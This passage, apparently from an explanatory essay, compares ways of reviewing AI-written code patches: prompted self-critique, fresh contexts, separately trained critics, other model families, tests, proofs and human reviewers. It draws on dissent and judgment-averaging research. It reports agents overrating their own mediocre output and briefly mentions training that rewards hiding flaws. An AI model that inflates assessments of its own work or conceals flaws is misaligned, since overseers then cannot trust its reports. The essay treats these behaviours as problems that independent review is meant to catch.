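|---|---|---|---|
| **New instructions** | A different objective, and attention to faults the model can recognise | Shared dispositions, persistent errors, and leniency if the context is the same | One more run |
| **Fresh context** | Less leniency toward its own work | Shared dispositions and errors | Rereading the code without the background |
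| **Separate rewards** | A trained objective of its own | Dispositions and errors that the rewards don't reach | Training, and a reliable way to score reviews |
| **Separate fine-tuning** | Freedom to change the critic's dispositions without changing the proposer's | Whatever both copies keep from their common starting point | A second model to train and maintain |
| **Another model family** | Fewer shared errors and dispositions | Errors common to many models | A second supplier, and perhaps a weaker critic |
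| **Test or proof** | No leniency and no dispositions | Every fault that nobody specified | Writing the specification |
| **A person** | Knowledge and motives that didn't come from training a model | Human haste and human blind spots | Time and pay |

The costs don't rise steadily down the table, because a test that requests a stranger's invoice is cheaper to run than any of the models once someone has written it.

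### Telling the critic to disagree

A model told to attack its own patch is much like a devil's advocate, someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred choice. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed.

In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They all favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received actually came from a program, which in some groups had one member argue for a much larger sum. Some participants believed that this was the member's own opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate, but both read the same arguments.

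Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts defending the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when she believes what she argues. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections in every condition. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who was known to disagree with her assigned position, and one who was known to agree with it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions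 than all three kinds of devil's advocacy, even though the third kind differed from sincere dissent only in that someone had asked her to argue the position.

These experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it. The objections were scripted, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether a devil's advocate finds fewer faults than a sincere critic. If any objection automatically blocks the invoice patch, the critic's sincerity makes no difference, since the ownership check is missing either way. But if a programmer decides whether to act on the objection, she may discount it because she knows the critic was told to object. The critic can overcome her doubt by including a request that actually opens a stranger's invoice.

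*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) is closer to the shop's question because it measured what information groups looked for. It put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, in which either everyone favoured the same option or one member favoured a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite. A critic that only plays a sceptic may likewise look in the wrong places. Still, a new prompt is worth trying first because it takes only one run, and the models in *Broken by Default* recognised most of their own vulnerabilities when they were told to look for them.

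### Asking the same mind twice

A critic in a fresh context attempts a problem a second time with the same knowledge, like a person guessing an unknown quantity twice. In 2008, Vul and Pashler showed with general knowledge questions that the average of a person's two guesses can be more accurate than the first guess. Averaging helped more when time had passed between the guesses, which they attributed to the guesses becoming more independent.

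Averaging helps most when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is off by 15, no better on average than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, which is off by 5.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to produce this effect without a delay. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events. Later, 51 of the students simply guessed again. The other 50 had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new guess based on those reasons. The researchers then averaged each student's two guesses, and for comparison also averaged the second group's first guesses with those of other students:

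| First guess averaged with | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **A repeated guess** | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| **A guess after considering why the first was wrong** | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| **Another student's guess** | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's own second opinion is worth about half as much as someone else's opinion. This comparison is uncertain because the confidence interval for the difference between the two just included zero.

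The benefit of the special instructions is even less certain. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, found that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20.2% of the time, while students given the instructions did so 0.7% of the time. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Every repeated answer counted as no improvement, so the median was zero for 29 of the 51 students. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years.

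Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their measure in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They argued that if people are reluctant to change their minds, an instruction that overcomes this reluctance deserves credit for it. But they accepted that the advantage of their instructions depends on the measure of accuracy. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses by one person helps.

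A model probably gains less from a second guess than a person does, because a fresh context doesn't change what the model knows. That would explain why Fortuna and Bertalanič gained so little from averaging thirty answers from the same model. The shop also can't average "approve" and "reject", so it depends on the second run to find a fault the first missed.

Rereading in the same context may help even less. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) asked small models that had ranked policy options to reread their reasoning and check that it followed from the values in their instructions. No model changed its vote in ten test runs.

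A fresh context can also leave out requirements the critic needs. If the shop explained earlier in the conversation that its support staff may open any invoice, a new critic won't know this and may reject code that correctly lets them do so. The shop should therefore give the critic the requirements, but not the proposer's arguments for the patch.

### How developers separate the roles

In March 2026 Anthropic described a system that builds complete applications over several hours. Its designer, Prithvi Rajasekaran, took the idea of pairing a generator with an evaluator from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. He first wrote criteria that let the evaluator grade matters of taste, such as whether a design is good.

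According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, agents consistently overrated mediocre work when they evaluated their own output, so Anthropic used a separate evaluator tuned to be sceptical. The evaluator operates the finished application through a browser and reports its faults to the generator. *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* (Phoenix, 2026) describes separating the two roles as far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) reports that the full system also has a planning agent.

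Nextpoint's *Article Review* summarises an analysis by Rick Hightower in which a single agent produced unusable software for $9 and a three-agent system produced a polished product for $200. This supports separating the roles, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the separation itself, because the three-agent system cost 22 times as much and added a planner, repeated rounds of work and tests of the running program. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same budget and browser as the three-agent system.

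The browser may be the most useful part for the web shop, because an evaluator that logs in as a customer and enters another invoice number will see a stranger's invoice. But the evaluator may not try this if it has the same blind spot as the generator.

Developers disagree about whether the evaluator also needs different weights from the proposer. Anthropic designed its system to get better work out of Claude, while GitHub's Rubber Duck deliberately uses a model from another family.

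### Separate rewards and separate weights

The self-play experiments showed that separate rewards can give the critic its own objective even if it shares its weights with the proposer. This addresses the problem of a shared objective more thoroughly than a prompt does, because the critic learns what to look for. But the developer needs patches with known faults to score the reviews. If nobody has recognised a certain kind of fault, the critic gets no reward for finding it, and the proposer and critic still share the error.

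With separate fine-tuning, the developer copies the model and trains the copy only as a critic. The critic can then learn to scrutinize tidy code much more closely without making the proposer slow or overcautious. Training the proposer also can't damage the critic, which matters most if that training rewards hiding flaws. However, both models start with the same knowledge. If the original model was wrong about who may see an invoice, and the critic's training didn't cover this, both will probably keep the error.

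Neither option is practical for many buyers. A company that rents a model usually can't decide how its maker rewards it in training, and a company that fine-tunes its own critic has to do so again whenever it moves to a newer model. Separate fine-tuning makes most sense for a company that reviews a lot of similar code and has kept a record of its past mistakes.

### A critic from another model family

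Sela's *Preserving Disagreement* provides some of the clearest evidence that different models can disagree where differently prompted copies of one model would not. In his policy deliberation system, the AI Council, three agents each argue for one option over three rounds. Seven evaluators then read the debate and rank the options, each from an assigned point of view such as security, simplicity or willingness to take risks.

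In the uniform version, one small model, Mistral-7B, played every part. In the mixed version, each evaluator was a different small model. Sela ran the uniform version 25 times and the mixed version 35 times on each of two questions, 120 deliberations in all. He measured how far the evaluators agreed on their first choice. If v of the seven evaluators choose the most popular option, the values he reports correspond to

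concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

An even split would score 0 and a unanimous vote 100%. Four votes out of seven score 35.7%.

| Question | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| **How to protect children while keeping families together** | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| **How to make city housing affordable** | 46.0% | 22.9% |

The mixed evaluators also reached different conclusions on housing. Public housing won 23 of the 25 uniform runs, but in the mixed runs rent control won 15, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. On child welfare, the same option won nearly every time in both kinds of run. It offered families more resources than the alternatives, so this agreement may have been justified.

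Sela matched each model to the point of view it expressed best, which may have added to the disagreement in the mixed version. The uniform version used only Mistral-7B, and another model might have agreed with itself less. But three of the mixed evaluators had the same point of view and still behaved differently, which suggests that the models themselves made a difference.

More disagreement doesn't mean better judgment, and Sela's questions had no correct answers. He points out that when Fang and colleagues ran debates about questions with correct answers, mixed groups converged as much as uniform ones. He thinks evidence leads different models to the same answer when a correct one exists, and that copies converge even without one because they share the same training.

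Whether a stranger can open an invoice has a correct answer, so by this reasoning the shop should expect different models to agree more about that than about whether a warning message is too alarming. A critic from another model family can still help. Lu and colleagues found that models gained more from checking answers by other families than from checking their own, and two critics can reach the same final answer because one has corrected the other.

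The shop could also use agreement to save money. *HCP-MAD* (2026) has two different agents answer a question separately and accepts the answer if they agree. Only disagreements go on to a longer debate. Applied to code review, this would let most patches through quickly and reserve people's time for disputed ones. But if both models overlook the missing ownership check, the invoice page will go to customers without further review.

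Using different models helps little if the system lets them influence one another too early. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 research proposals that groups of agents had written on 20 topics, and estimated the effective number of different ideas using the Vendi score. Groups of three produced about 3.1 effective ideas (1.03 per agent) and groups of seven about 3.3 (0.47 per agent), so the four extra agents added almost nothing.

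The way agents worked together also mattered. Groups of junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08 for diversity, compared with 4.65 for experts from different fields, though the experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality. Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking with groups of mixed models, and they attribute the collapse mainly to how the agents interacted. They measured the variety of ideas, not the number of faults found, but the result is a good reason for the shop to collect each critic's verdict before showing it any other opinion. A prompt that attributes the patch to a senior engineer might also make the critic defer to it.

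### Tests, proofs and people

A test that requests another customer's invoice will catch the missing ownership check, no matter who wrote the patch. But tests will miss a fault that appears only when a customer downloads several invoices at once, unless someone wrote a test for that too.

A proof can cover every customer and invoice. It would have to establish that

for every customer c and invoice i: if the page shows i to c, then i belongs to c

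An automated solver can sometimes prove such a rule or find a case that breaks it, but it checks only the rule it is given. That rule is wrong if support staff also need to see invoices, and the proof doesn't cover a second page that emails the same invoices. Writing the right rule takes judgment, so someone who took no part in the patch should write it, as in the safeguards for auditing.

A person is the most distinct critic on the list and usually the slowest. She may know that a customer once complained about a leaked invoice, or that the law treats invoices as personal data. She can also sincerely disagree with the patch. But she may be tired, and if she wrote the request for the patch, she may have made the same mistake about what the page should do. The shop will get more from her time if she decides who may see an invoice and leaves a test that checks the page against that decision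 whenever the page changes.

### When a weaker critic is better

The main objection to using a different model as the critic is that it may be worse at reviewing code, since the proposer is often the best model the team can afford.

How much weakness the shop can accept depends on how unevenly the strong model's errors fall. Let μ be its average error rate and σ² the variance of that rate between tasks. If it misses flaws at the same rates as it makes them, the share of its own flaws that it misses is

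μ + σ²/μ

A critic whose errors are unrelated to the model's is better than self-checking if it misses a smaller share of the model's flaws than the model itself would. A model with a 10% chance of erring on every task would miss 10% of its own flaws, so a different critic has to be just as good. But a model with a 73% error rate on a tenth of tasks and 3% on the rest, which also averages 10%, would miss 54% of its own flaws. A different critic could then miss half of all flaws and still catch more of this model's flaws than the model itself would.

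Herzog and Hertwig derive a similar limit for averaging two guesses. A second guess on the same side of the truth as the first helps only if it is more accurate, but one on the opposite side can help even if its error is almost three times that of the first. For example, if the truth is 100 and the first guess is 110, averaging it with 75 gives a closer estimate than 110 alone, while averaging it with 65 gives a worse one.

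False alarms may change which critic the shop should choose. Suppose 100 of its next 1,000 patches have a flaw. As critic, the strong model misses 54 of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound patches, or 45. A weaker model from another family misses 40 flaws but wrongly rejects 20% of the sound patches, or 180. The weaker critic catches 14 more flaws but raises 135 more false alarms, nearly ten for each extra flaw. The extra false alarms are worth accepting for a page that can leak customers' invoices, but not for one that displays opening hours.

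The shop can also use both critics and let either one stop a patch. If their misses are unrelated, about 22 flaws get through, but false alarms rise to 216. When one critic is weak, this works better than a debate, provided the critics never see each other's reviews, because the weak one then can't lead the strong one to drop a correct objection. Sela cites research in which weak models made mixed debates worse, and his own small models often gave up their positions after reading a single relevant counterargument.

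Giving the better critic more weight doesn't always help. In the AI Council, Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its assigned values, then weighted the votes by these scores. Concentration fell from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but rose from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing, where the two highest-scoring points of view usually favoured the same option. The rise on housing was not statistically significant, but it illustrates how weighting by quality can remove some of the disagreement that mixing models was meant to provide.

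A strong critic with the same weights is probably better for a patch that changes how the shop calculates tax across a dozen files, because a weaker model may be unable to follow the changes. A weaker critic with different training is better when the fault is easy to understand but the proposer's model keeps overlooking it, as may be true of the ownership check. To test whether a new critic is an improvement, the shop can collect flawed patches that its current critic approved, then count how many of those the new critic rejects and how many sound patches it rejects.
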